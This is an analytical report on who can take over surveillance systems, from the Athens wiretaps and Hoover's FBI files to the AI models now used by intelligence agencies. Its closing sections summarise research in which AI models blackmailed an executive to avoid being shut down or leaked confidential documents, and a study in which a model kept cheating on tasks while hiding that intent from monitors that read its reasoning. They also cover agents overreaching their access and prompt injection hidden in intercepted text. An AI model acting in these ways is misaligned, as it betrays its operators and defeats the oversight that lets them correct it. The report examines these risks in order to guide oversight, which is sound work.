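Public findings from recent years are brief and rarely single out privileged access. The most important comes from an accounting firm that tested the NSA's information security between October 2024 and May 2025. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for April to September of that year summarises the results. The firm found 13 problems in five of the six areas it examined, including the protection of systems and the detection of intrusions or misuse. It attributed them to managers who did not consistently carry out and enforce the agency's security policies. The NSA's security programme scored below four out of five for maturity, the minimum for a programme to count as effective under the government's definition.

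That result is less damning than it sounds, because a reasonably sound programme can still score below four, and the summary doesn't give the NSA's actual score. The result also covers all of information security, not just administrators' accounts. But inconsistent enforcement is a recurring complaint. The auditors made it in 2016 about server racks and the approval of privileged users. In 2018 the same inspector general's office reported "many instances of noncompliance" with rules for securing networks, systems and data, according to an EPIC summary that the privacy blogger Dissent reposted as *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (2018).

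The inspector general's preceding *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), for October 2024 to March 2025, mentions several related reviews in a sentence or two each. One found that controls could be improved over a system for developing software, the type of system from which the CIA's tools had been stolen. Another found that staff had used certain electronic equipment in ways that broke the NSA's security procedures, and a third recommended better guidance on handling mission data. The NSA agreed to all the recommendations, but the office's list of unfinished recommendations still includes one from March 2011, more than two years before the first Snowden story. The list identifies recommendations only by number, so readers cannot tell which concern access.

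On the other hand, the inspector general opened no investigations of leaks of classified information to the press between October 2024 and September 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but the CIA discovered its own loss only a year later, when it was announced publicly.

Information on the intelligence agencies as a whole is even less complete. In legislation for the 2023 fiscal year, Congress asked for audits of how well they follow insider-threat policies. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026, lists these audits as still under way, along with an inspection of the security of certain national security systems.

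By law, the same office may have direct access to any information it needs, but it has no technical means of reaching most records outside the intelligence director's office. It must often ask the agencies for them, and the people who provide them may be close to the person under investigation or even work for that person. The office reported substantial delays and warned that this arrangement creates opportunities for concealment. An administrator may thus be able to open records that an inspector has to request. Giving inspectors their own access would make oversight more independent, but it would also create more accounts with broad access that someone would have to monitor.

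### Why the accounts stay broad

Agencies keep giving people broad accounts because maintenance and information-sharing seem to require them. The NSA told the auditors that the policy of "need to share versus need to know" and a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies had completely changed how its technical staff worked, and that it did most of the technical work for this environment. The House committee expected the environment to improve security overall but also to create new risks. A shared system lets the agencies enforce the same rules everywhere, but an administrator who runs part of it may be able to reach several agencies' data.

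The NSA's re-enrolment is some evidence that the need is real. Users had to justify their privileged access in writing, and the number of approved users still kept growing. But approval may have been too easy. The auditors wanted the agency to make its approvers follow consistent procedures and to regularly compare the number of privileged users with what the work required. Without that comparison, the growth could reflect either real demand or habit.

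At the CIA, units built their own mission systems because they wanted particular functions and more speed than the central IT department offered. The task force conceded that these systems often served a valid purpose, but it thought that the developers' culture had too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and that letting units police themselves had exposed the agency to unacceptable risk. It recommended dividing up the most sensitive tools, and the people who worked on them, under strict need-to-know rules. Such divisions can lead to duplicated work, since a developer who can't see a colleague's code may spend weeks writing the same thing again.

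Some accounts must therefore remain powerful for the work to get done, but that doesn't excuse most of the failures. Sharing intelligence didn't require leaving a server rack unlocked or losing a list of administrators. An agency can monitor administrators without reducing users' access to data, and two-person control slows only the actions it covers. These checks matter most for accounts whose access an agency can't narrow. By 2016, three years into its reforms, the NSA still did not fully monitor its privileged users, and the CIA's developers' network had no such monitoring.

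## Has one person or group ever taken control of a surveillance system?

Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Teixeira took secrets out of American agencies, but none of them took control of an agency's surveillance. Some of the employees in the LOVEINT cases came closer by ordering collection on partners and acquaintances, but each controlled the recording of only a few phones. Taking control on a larger scale is rare, or at least rarely discovered. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used a phone company's interception function to tap the prime minister and about 100 other people. Hackers linked to China later got into the systems that American carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. J. Edgar Hoover could direct the FBI's surveillance for decades because he was its director.

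### The Athens wiretaps

Many phone networks have a built-in function for lawful interception, which copies a customer's calls to the police under a court warrant. Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, received this function in a software upgrade in early 2003 but wasn't using it. Greece had no decree on how to carry out taps until March 2005. The company also hadn't bought the companion program in which staff enter authorised taps, so auditors had no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps actually in place.

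*The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, uses testimony to the Greek parliament to reconstruct what happened next. In early August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders added their own software to the company's exchanges. The software switched on the interception function and hid the taps from the company's administrators. Whenever a tapped phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to a prepaid mobile phone, on which the intruders could listen to it and probably record it.

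The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and senior naval staff. They also included peace activists, members of civil rights groups and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy.

The taps lasted about seven months. The Greek government's first public statement dated them from June 2004, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, but Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline suggests that the intruders were still getting their prepaid phones then. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some customers' text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the exchanges, to investigate. Ericsson reported the unauthorised software on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive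 in Greece ordered his technicians to remove it.

The removal ended the taps but made the intruders harder to catch. Prevelakis and Spinellis think it almost certainly alerted them before the police could locate the prepaid phones. The intruders may have been warned even before the removal, since in the paper's timeline the phones went silent on 4 March, the day Ericsson told Vodafone. That summer an upgrade wiped Vodafone's access logs, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books for the period of the faulty update. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

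The intruders' identity is still disputed. Prevelakis and Spinellis's article describes several theories, including that they were insiders at Vodafone, employees of a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson's exchanges, or an American spy agency. Greek investigators came to favour the American agency theory. In February 2015 they issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a former US embassy employee whom they suspected of buying some of the prepaid phones (Greek Reporter, 2015). A prosecutor later proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*.

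The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) gives a fuller account. An unnamed former American intelligence official said that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to help protect the Olympics from terrorists. The official said the agency was supposed to remove them after the Games, but instead switched them off, left them in place and then switched them on again without telling the Greeks or the CIA's station chief in Athens. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment, and Basil did not respond to requests for an interview.

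The physical evidence for an American role is stronger than the evidence that Greece approved the first taps. Investigators found that somebody had put the SIM card from one of the prepaid phones into a phone registered to the embassy, while the claim that Greece approved the taps depends largely on anonymous sources. If the claim is true, the intruder had permission at first, and Greece made a mistake much like the CIA's with Schulte by failing to make sure that access ended when the reason for it did.

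The day after the removal order, relatives found Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, dead in his flat. Nobody has established that he had any part in the wiretapping. The European court later ruled that Greece's investigation of his death was incomplete, according to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*.

### Salt Typhoon and the American carriers

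A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered surveillance. Each carrier therefore has a system that holds the government's wiretap requests. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, had reached several of these systems. The group had broken into at least nine American carriers and dozens more abroad over about two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

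In the April 2025 notice behind that article, the FBI listed what the hackers had stolen: logs of customers' calls, a limited number of private communications, and "select information subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests". The hackers accessed the communications of people including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were campaigning for the White House at the time. The FBI did not give the number of victims, and the call logs may cover far more people than the private communications do.

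The notice does not establish that the hackers took control of the wiretap systems. Reading a list of the government's targets is a serious theft, but someone in control could also add names to the list. The FBI did not say whether the hackers had ordered any taps through these systems or had obtained the private communications in some other way. The wiretap systems may not have been their main goal. A senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had "much broader" aims and that these systems were one of several targets (Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024)). Investigators had earlier wondered whether the hackers wanted information on surveillance under FISA, but Fortune (2024) reported that officials had come to suspect a wider search for Americans' data.

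The Athens taps ended within days of their discovery, whereas the American carriers struggled to get the hackers out. Officials said in December 2024 that they had no timeline for removing them completely, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The following month the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement in the intrusions. China's embassy has repeatedly denied that Beijing attacks American systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had tacitly admitted at a secret meeting to hacking American infrastructure, though they may not have been discussing these intrusions.

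*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the American government received a warning about four years before the hack that weaknesses in the national phone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards after the intrusions but later withdrew them. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary security standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

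In a separate breach, intruders got into one of the FBI's own unclassified networks through a third party. The network stored records of whom the FBI's surveillance targets were contacting, though not what they said. The FBI began investigating abnormal activity there on 17 February 2026, and the exposed data included targets' phone numbers (Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026)). Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that the FBI used the affected networks to manage wiretaps. Press reports pointed to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a definite link.

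### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and the bureau that preceded it from 1924 until he died in 1972. His position gave him control of the agents, wiretaps and files, so he did not need to break into anything. The main evidence on how he used them comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* concludes that the ability to gather information "without effective restraints" gave the FBI "enormous power".

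Much of this power came from a procedure called the name check. A White House aide sent the FBI a name, and the bureau looked it up in a general index and reported what its files contained. It did no new investigation, so it passed on years-old allegations without checking whether they were true. In 1967, after seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam, President Johnson's staff asked the FBI for information on each of them, and the bureau supplied it. The entry on one senator recorded that he had called the FBI a threat to America. Johnson's White House also requested checks on journalists, authors who disputed the official account of President Kennedy's assassination, and ordinary citizens who had sent telegrams opposing the war.

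The FBI offered presidents political information without being asked, and it collected material on its own critics. According to the committee, the bureau favoured neither party, and these practices strengthened its position no matter who was in power.

There is no count of Hoover's targets to compare with the hundred or so phones in Athens. The Church Committee described "massive files" on lawful groups and law-abiding citizens, some of whom had only associated unknowingly with communists or socialists. The number of files would in any case exaggerate the number of people under close surveillance, because the FBI did not listen to the calls of everyone it had a file on.

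How much control Hoover had is also debatable. The Church Committee found that presidents and attorneys general had encouraged domestic surveillance and benefited from it, and that attorneys general had until recently failed to set limits on it. The politicians the FBI was meant to serve often got what they asked for, so Hoover's FBI is only a partial case of capture. Hoover also sometimes wanted less surveillance than they did. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* describe how Tom Huston, an aide to President Nixon, grew frustrated that the White House could not anticipate domestic protesters' plans. William Sullivan, one of Hoover's assistant directors, encouraged Huston to help remove Hoover's restraints on intelligence collection, and in 1970 Huston pressed for a presidential review of collection methods.

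Hoover controlled the FBI until he died, and no president or investigation removed him. Time reported that a congressional subcommittee was still trying to find out three years after his death what had happened to his personal files on critics and public figures.

### What control required beyond access

Anyone who takes over a surveillance system first has to choose whom to watch. The Athens intruders could enter any phone number, but the exchange didn't handle names or jobs, so somebody had to find out which phones belonged to ministers, admirals and activists. Hoover had an index and thousands of employees to do this work. The Salt Typhoon hackers could learn whom the American government had chosen to watch, which is valuable, but there is no public proof that they chose targets themselves.

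Secrecy was essential in Athens and much less so elsewhere. The intruders had to hide from the people who ran the exchanges every day, and they had to return to change the list of numbers and maintain the software. One of those updates exposed them. They also had an unusual advantage because nobody at Vodafone was using the interception function. If the police had been using it daily, more people could have noticed something odd.

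Hoover didn't have to hide from the operators because they worked for him. The Salt Typhoon hackers were outsiders, but they remained in some networks even after the owners found them. Discovery therefore ends an intruder's control only if the owner can also shut the intruder out.

Anyone who takes over a surveillance system also needs a way to receive what it collects. In Athens, the intruders used prepaid phones, 14 of them according to the European court. If each phone could take only one call at a time, the intruders could follow at most 14 conversations at once, out of more than 100 tapped phones. The prepaid phones also left a trail of shop purchases and aerial signals in central Athens, which led investigators towards the embassy. Hackers who steal data over the internet don't have to buy phones, but they still have to send the data somewhere. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US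 despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found a Chinese state-owned carrier's network in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

Finally, somebody has to understand the material and be in a position to act on it. A recording of a defence minister is of little use to a person who can't tell which remark matters or has nobody to pass it to. Hoover could send a memorandum to the president. A foreign intelligence service has analysts, agents and a government behind it, which is one reason to suspect a state in both of the telephone cases. Snowden could read a great deal but had to rely on journalists to make use of his documents. A person acting alone would find it very hard to meet all these requirements, though whether an AI could do so by itself is a separate question.

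### What the captors gained

A person or group that takes control of a surveillance system could learn secrets, get early warning of an opponent's plans, gain leverage over people who fear exposure, or feed false reports to decision-makers. The evidence is stronger for some of these gains than for others.

| Gain | Athens | Salt Typhoon | Hoover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Very likely, though nobody has found recordings | Confirmed by the FBI | Documented |
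| Early warning | No known use | Possible from the copied wiretap records | Documented, for the White House |
| Leverage | None known | None known | Documented fear of the files |
| False reports | To the network's operators only | None known | Distorted and unverified information |

Knowledge is the best supported of the four, but Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that nobody knows how many calls the intruders in the Athens case recorded or even listened to. John Brady Kiesling, a former American diplomat in Athens, told The Intercept that he saw no evidence that the wiretapping did the US government "any good". It may still have been useful, since a government that benefited would be unlikely to say so.

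The most obvious use for a stolen list of wiretap targets is early warning. If China knew which of its agents the FBI was watching, it could withdraw them or tell them to cut off their contacts. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, made this point to Nextgov/FCW about the 2026 breach of the FBI's system. The danger is plausible, but no public case shows a spy escaping because of either breach. Hoover's FBI did give the White House early warning about politics, reporting on lobbying against an administration's bills and on the strategy behind a challenge to delegates at a party convention.

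Hoover's is the only case with documented leverage. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that public men could lose their freedom of speech and action "quite as effectively by the fear of surveillance as by the fact". The Church Committee found that many people in Congress and the administration believed, correctly, that the FBI had damaging information on politicians. This is good evidence of fear, but not of blackmail, which requires a threat. Hoover may rarely have needed to make one, because a politician who suspected that the FBI had a file on him could decide not to criticise the bureau, and that decision would leave no record.

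The evidence for false reports is the weakest. The intruders' software in Athens misled Vodafone's administrators by making the exchanges look untouched, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered a call or fed the Greek government a false conversation. Hoover's FBI came closer. The committee found that it "distorted and exaggerated facts" in its efforts against groups it considered a threat to society, and its six-year campaign to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation included approaches to two Catholic cardinals. But slanting a report or passing on an old rumour is different from inserting invented intercepts into a surveillance system. Outsiders are also less likely to discover successful deception than any of the other gains, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

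### Does holding the data give power?

Holding surveillance data does not give someone the authority to arrest people or command those who can, though Hoover's long career seems to show that it brings power. The Athens intruders could listen to the prime minister for seven months, but the police, the ministries and the armed forces continued to take their orders from the Greek government throughout. No decision is known to have changed because of the taps. The intruders could not even protect their own software once a company executive had ordered its removal.

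The strongest reply is that someone who takes control of a surveillance system doesn't need to command the police if the people who do are afraid of them. Presidents could have dismissed Hoover, and none did. But we can't tell from his case how much of his influence came from the files, because he also commanded the FBI's agents, had public prestige and did favours for the presidents he served. The committee observed that the bureau "depended on politicians for support".

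An argument over telephone records shows the limits of Hoover's position. During the 1968 election, Johnson's White House wanted to know whom the Republican candidates had called from Albuquerque. Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, refused to contact the telephone company late in the evening. Johnson then came on the line and reminded DeLoach that he was commander in chief. Hoover told DeLoach to stand his ground but ordered the check the next day, so whatever he had in his files on Johnson did not enable him to refuse for longer than a night. The check found only calls by the staff of Spiro Agnew, the vice-presidential candidate.

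In another dispute, the man who held the surveillance records was reportedly afraid of the man who commanded the agents. Sullivan, the assistant director who wanted Hoover's restraints removed, had given sensitive records to Robert Mardian at the Justice Department. According to Time, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman testified that Mardian feared for his safety and believed Hoover's agents were watching him and would eventually break in to recover the records. This is a second-hand account of one man's fears, and it doesn't prove that Hoover planned anything of the kind. On Nixon's instructions, Ehrlichman collected the records and put them in a White House safe.

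## What access do AI systems now get, and how have they behaved with it?

Hoover needed thousands of employees to index and read what the FBI collected. American intelligence agencies now want AI to do part of that work, and they are turning to the companies that make consumer chatbots. The agencies have disclosed some of the models and a few of the tasks, but very little about what the models can search, order or change.

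### AI at the NSA

The NSA has used AI for decades. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, the agency's AI tools help it gather information on foreign governments, process human language, search networks for threats and monitor its own analysts. Some checks on human accounts may therefore already depend on AI.

Large language models, which can summarise documents, write code and operate other software, have made the NSA more ambitious. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland. He did not name the models the agency already uses. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a service that a company controls, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. A model can reach far more in some of these arrangements than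 in others.

The best-documented example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first limited it to about 40 organisations, and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was one of them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA used the model to look for weaknesses first in its own systems and then in Microsoft's. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute.

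Later, the New York Times reported that the NSA was testing how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and the Financial Times reported that the agency was using it for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it isn't clear whether those engineers take part in live operations. These reports describe hacking or defence against hacking, and none of them shows Mythos searching intercepted communications.

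In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of the security of internal networks (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The correction rules out the model having acted on its own, but leaves open how far it got. If Warner's version is even partly right, permissions can seriously understate what a capable agent could reach, much as Snowden's own permissions understated what he could reach with a colleague's credentials.

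The same month, the NSA lost some of its access. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that on 12 June the government directed Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, which shut out many of the company's own employees. Anthropic pulled back the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

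The episode had nothing to do with how the model behaved, but it shows that people outside the NSA can cut off NSA staff from an AI system at short notice, at least when a company controls the service. That gives the government another way to stop a dangerous model, but an agency that relies on one model may also lose it in the middle of its work.

### The CIA and the Pentagon's networks

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part in writing the report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) mentions the report without that detail, so it is uncertain how independently the software worked.

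Within two years, the agency expects to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms, where they will draft key judgments, edit text, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends. An assistant needs continuing access to the data to look for trends, whereas it needs only the draft to edit text. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

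Osiris, an earlier CIA system, had more clearly limited access. According to Fortune (2024), it summarises and answers questions about unclassified material that is publicly or commercially available, and thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it by 2024. Because the material was unclassified, even a serious failure by Osiris would have exposed few secrets.

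That boundary no longer holds across the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published under the department's newer name, the War Department, permits "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the tools. A model on a classified network also can't necessarily open everything stored there.

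Anthropic is not on the list, although its Claude model had been one of the few language models approved for the department's classified networks. Claude ran there under a 2024 deal with Palantir, which supplied the software platform, and Amazon, which supplied the cloud service (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it. A supplier's terms can limit how an agency uses a model, but an agency with several suppliers can choose the one with the loosest terms.

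### Sifting the collected data

The NSA also wants AI to help analysts sift its vast stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency is setting up a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation that should be fully running in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*).

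The main practical limit on an XKEYSCORE analyst is the time it takes to read the records, and AI that reads faster would weaken that limit. One person would have needed about 1,300 years to read a single month's records from 2012. If 1,000 copies of a model each processed ten records a second, they would finish in about seven weeks. The speeds are invented, but they show how a search that was allowed in 2012 but took too long to be useful could become practical without any change to the analyst's account.

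Language models also process text differently from older software. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that they can combine thousands of documents and interpret slang or allusions, which could help the NSA understand its foreign targets. The same ability would work on the large volume of Americans' e-mails and calls in the agency's databases.

Kosiba said a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and make sure that the agency complies with the law. If a model reads 10,000 messages and flags 20, an analyst can check the 20, but finding out whether the model missed something in the other 9,980, or should not have read them, requires a separate review.

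No published account establishes whether any model at the NSA can query a database of intercepts or order new collection. The ACLU (2024) thought the agencies might be using AI to select new surveillance targets, which would be close to ordering new collection. Lassiter requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act (*NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*), but the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that any existed.

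### Three ways to give an AI access

In the simplest arrangement, a model gets only the text a user pastes in. An analyst might copy ten of the arms broker's messages into a chat window and ask for a summary. The model can't look up the phone number 555-0142 or open an eleventh message. Its summary may still be wrong or slanted, but the analyst can check it against the originals.

An agent that uses its user's permissions can run the search itself. The database treats it as the analyst, so it can open everything the analyst can, including material unrelated to the broker. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what the agent needs, but the agent also inherits every old mistake in the analyst's permissions. Teixeira's account let him read far outside his duties, and an agent using that account could have read the same documents much faster. Unless the system marks the agent's actions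 separately, the audit log will show the analyst's name beside searches the analyst never saw.

The third arrangement gives the agent its own account, which the agency could limit to searching for 555-0142 in one database for one week. But an agent that serves many analysts may need more access than any of them has, and this creates a new danger. An analyst without approval for a compartment might ask the agent, which does have approval, to fetch something from it, and the agent might comply. Security specialists call a trusted program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

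| Arrangement | What the AI can reach | Name in the audit log | Position in the 2026 Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes text in | The pasted text | The user's, if the system keeps a log | Outside its main subject |
| The agent borrows the user's permissions | Everything the user's account can open | Often only the user's | Conflicts with the advice to give each agent its own identity |
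| The agent has its own account | Whatever the agency grants it | The agent's | Favoured, with minimal permissions and for low-risk tasks |

### What the official guidance allows

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance in the table, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with help from the NSA and other Five Eyes cyber security agencies. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and does not override an intelligence agency's own rules.

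The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that a system can recognise it and refuse any agent not on an approved list. An agent with its own identity can still have narrow permissions. One of the agencies' examples of excessive access is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The best arrangement may therefore combine two of the three, so that the agent acts under its own identity but can open only what both the task and the user's permissions allow for each request.

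They also advise checking permission at every request, because a system that checks only when the agent starts up may keep accepting an approval that no longer applies. The CIA similarly left Schulte with administrator powers after his transfer. For sensitive powers, they recommend credentials that expire when the task ends, and they would forbid agents to change their own privileges.

One invented scenario in the guidance involves an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and tidy up some security logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs because its account allows both, even though the employee has no authority to delete anything. The guidance therefore calls for agents to have no write access to logs, and for a human to review any request to delete them.

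The agencies extend two-person control to software. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a human also approve high-risk ones. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent allowed to decide this could conclude that none do.

Other official advice is similar. In December 2025, the NSA and its partners issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. In May 2026, the NSA published security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations may need live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

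The NSA's plans are hard to reconcile with "low-risk and non-sensitive", since intercepted conversations are about as sensitive as data can be. President Trump's June directive also requires the agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. The NSA could answer that a model that only sorts messages for an analyst isn't an agent as the guidance defines it. That answer would be reasonable for software that reads a fixed set of files and returns a list, but not for software that can choose its own searches.

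### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of AI as an insider comes from Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues placed 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read company e-mail and send messages without anyone's approval.

In the main scenario, the e-mails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. The researchers recorded whether the model threatened to expose him. In the version where the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor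 whose aims matched their goal. Models from every developer engaged in blackmail, leaking or similar conduct in at least some trials.

The models needed little access to do this. An e-mail account let them read messages, which is the first level of reach, and send them. Explicit instructions against the harmful acts made them less common but did not eliminate them.

One objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers put the threat and the compromising secret close together in a short set of e-mails, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A real inbox contains many irrelevant messages, and a real employee under threat can complain, argue or do nothing. The researchers acknowledged these problems and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

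A model may also suspect that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. This is evidence against the idea that the models were simply playing along with an obvious fiction. But what a model writes about its situation is imperfect evidence of what drives its behaviour, and the researchers did not assign trials to the two groups at random.

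### Further evidence on behaviour

The Five Eyes guidance also warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for deception, and that an agent may conceal security flaws it finds or misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Concealment may matter more to an intelligence agency than blackmail does, because the agency can deal only with misconduct it discovers.

Overseers can check a model's conduct by reading its written reasoning, but training can make this check unreliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. When the training pressure was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. An overseer who read only the reasoning could have thought the model's conduct had improved.

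Agents that work in teams may also mislead one another. The Five Eyes agencies warn that one compromised agent can spread false information to others that trust it, and that agents may accept an earlier agent's invented output as true. This risk is relevant to the CIA's plan for teams of agents and to the agencies' own suggestion that several agents approve an action of moderate risk. If five agents repeat one another's mistakes, their approval is much weaker evidence than five independent judgments, so the human approval that the guidance adds for high-risk actions looks wise.

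Incidents have also occurred in actual use. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned the public about one that it said illustrated "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". The directorate explains that, in general, an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted, and that vague instructions, weak boundaries and an ability to exploit software flaws all raise the risk. Such an agent has no plan to betray anyone, but an intelligence agency would still have a serious problem if the shortcut involved opening a database that the agent had no reason to open.

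### From an invented office to a real agency

One clear example in a test like Anthropic's is enough to establish that a model is capable of a kind of behaviour. Such tests can also compare models in the same scenario or measure whether an instruction helps. They can't measure how likely an agent at the NSA is to misbehave. The 96 per cent figure comes from trials that researchers designed to provoke blackmail, and agents rarely face such a situation in ordinary work.

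Reassuring results have the opposite weakness, because tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is probably below about 0.3 per cent (the usual 95 per cent bound is three divided by the number of tests). At a rate just under that bound, an agent that faced 100,000 such situations a day would misbehave almost 300 times a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that. The bound also holds only if the real situations resemble the tests.

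Published experiments on AI agents may not closely resemble conditions inside a real agency. The Five Eyes agencies warn that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that AI agents may behave differently while being evaluated. A real agency also has old permissions, shared folders and misfiled documents that an invented office lacks, and few outside researchers could build a faithful copy of a classified network. An agency could run tests on its own systems with false data, as its red teams already do for security. Those results would be more informative than any published experiment, though the public would probably never see them.

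### AI that outsiders turn against its owner

A model that passed all these tests could still be dangerous if someone else took control of it. The Five Eyes guidance describes how an attacker who compromises one minor tool in an agent's workflow can gain all the agent's privileges. The attacker's actions then appear under a trusted name, so the records look legitimate and the owner may be slow to notice.

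In an invented scenario, an AI agent manages an organisation's purchasing and has broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker can use that access to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. An organisation's own AI can thus become part of an attack on it, roughly as Vodafone Greece's unused interception function did in Athens.

Attackers can hide instructions for an agent in an e-mail or web page that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A surveillance agency is more exposed to this than most organisations because an agent that sifts intercepts spends its time reading text written by other people, including the agency's adversaries. A target who suspected that software was reading his messages could put instructions for it in them. The guidance recommends filtering such material and treating it as less trustworthy than the owner's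 instructions, but describes strong controls on inputs as only a partial remedy.

The damage an attacker can do by hijacking a model depends on the account the model uses. If the model sees only ten pasted messages, the attacker could corrupt a summary or expose those messages. If it is an agent with an analyst's permissions, the attacker could search whatever the analyst could, provided there was also a way to get the results out. If it has an administrator's account, the attacker could change records and permissions, even if the model had never shown any tendency to misuse them.

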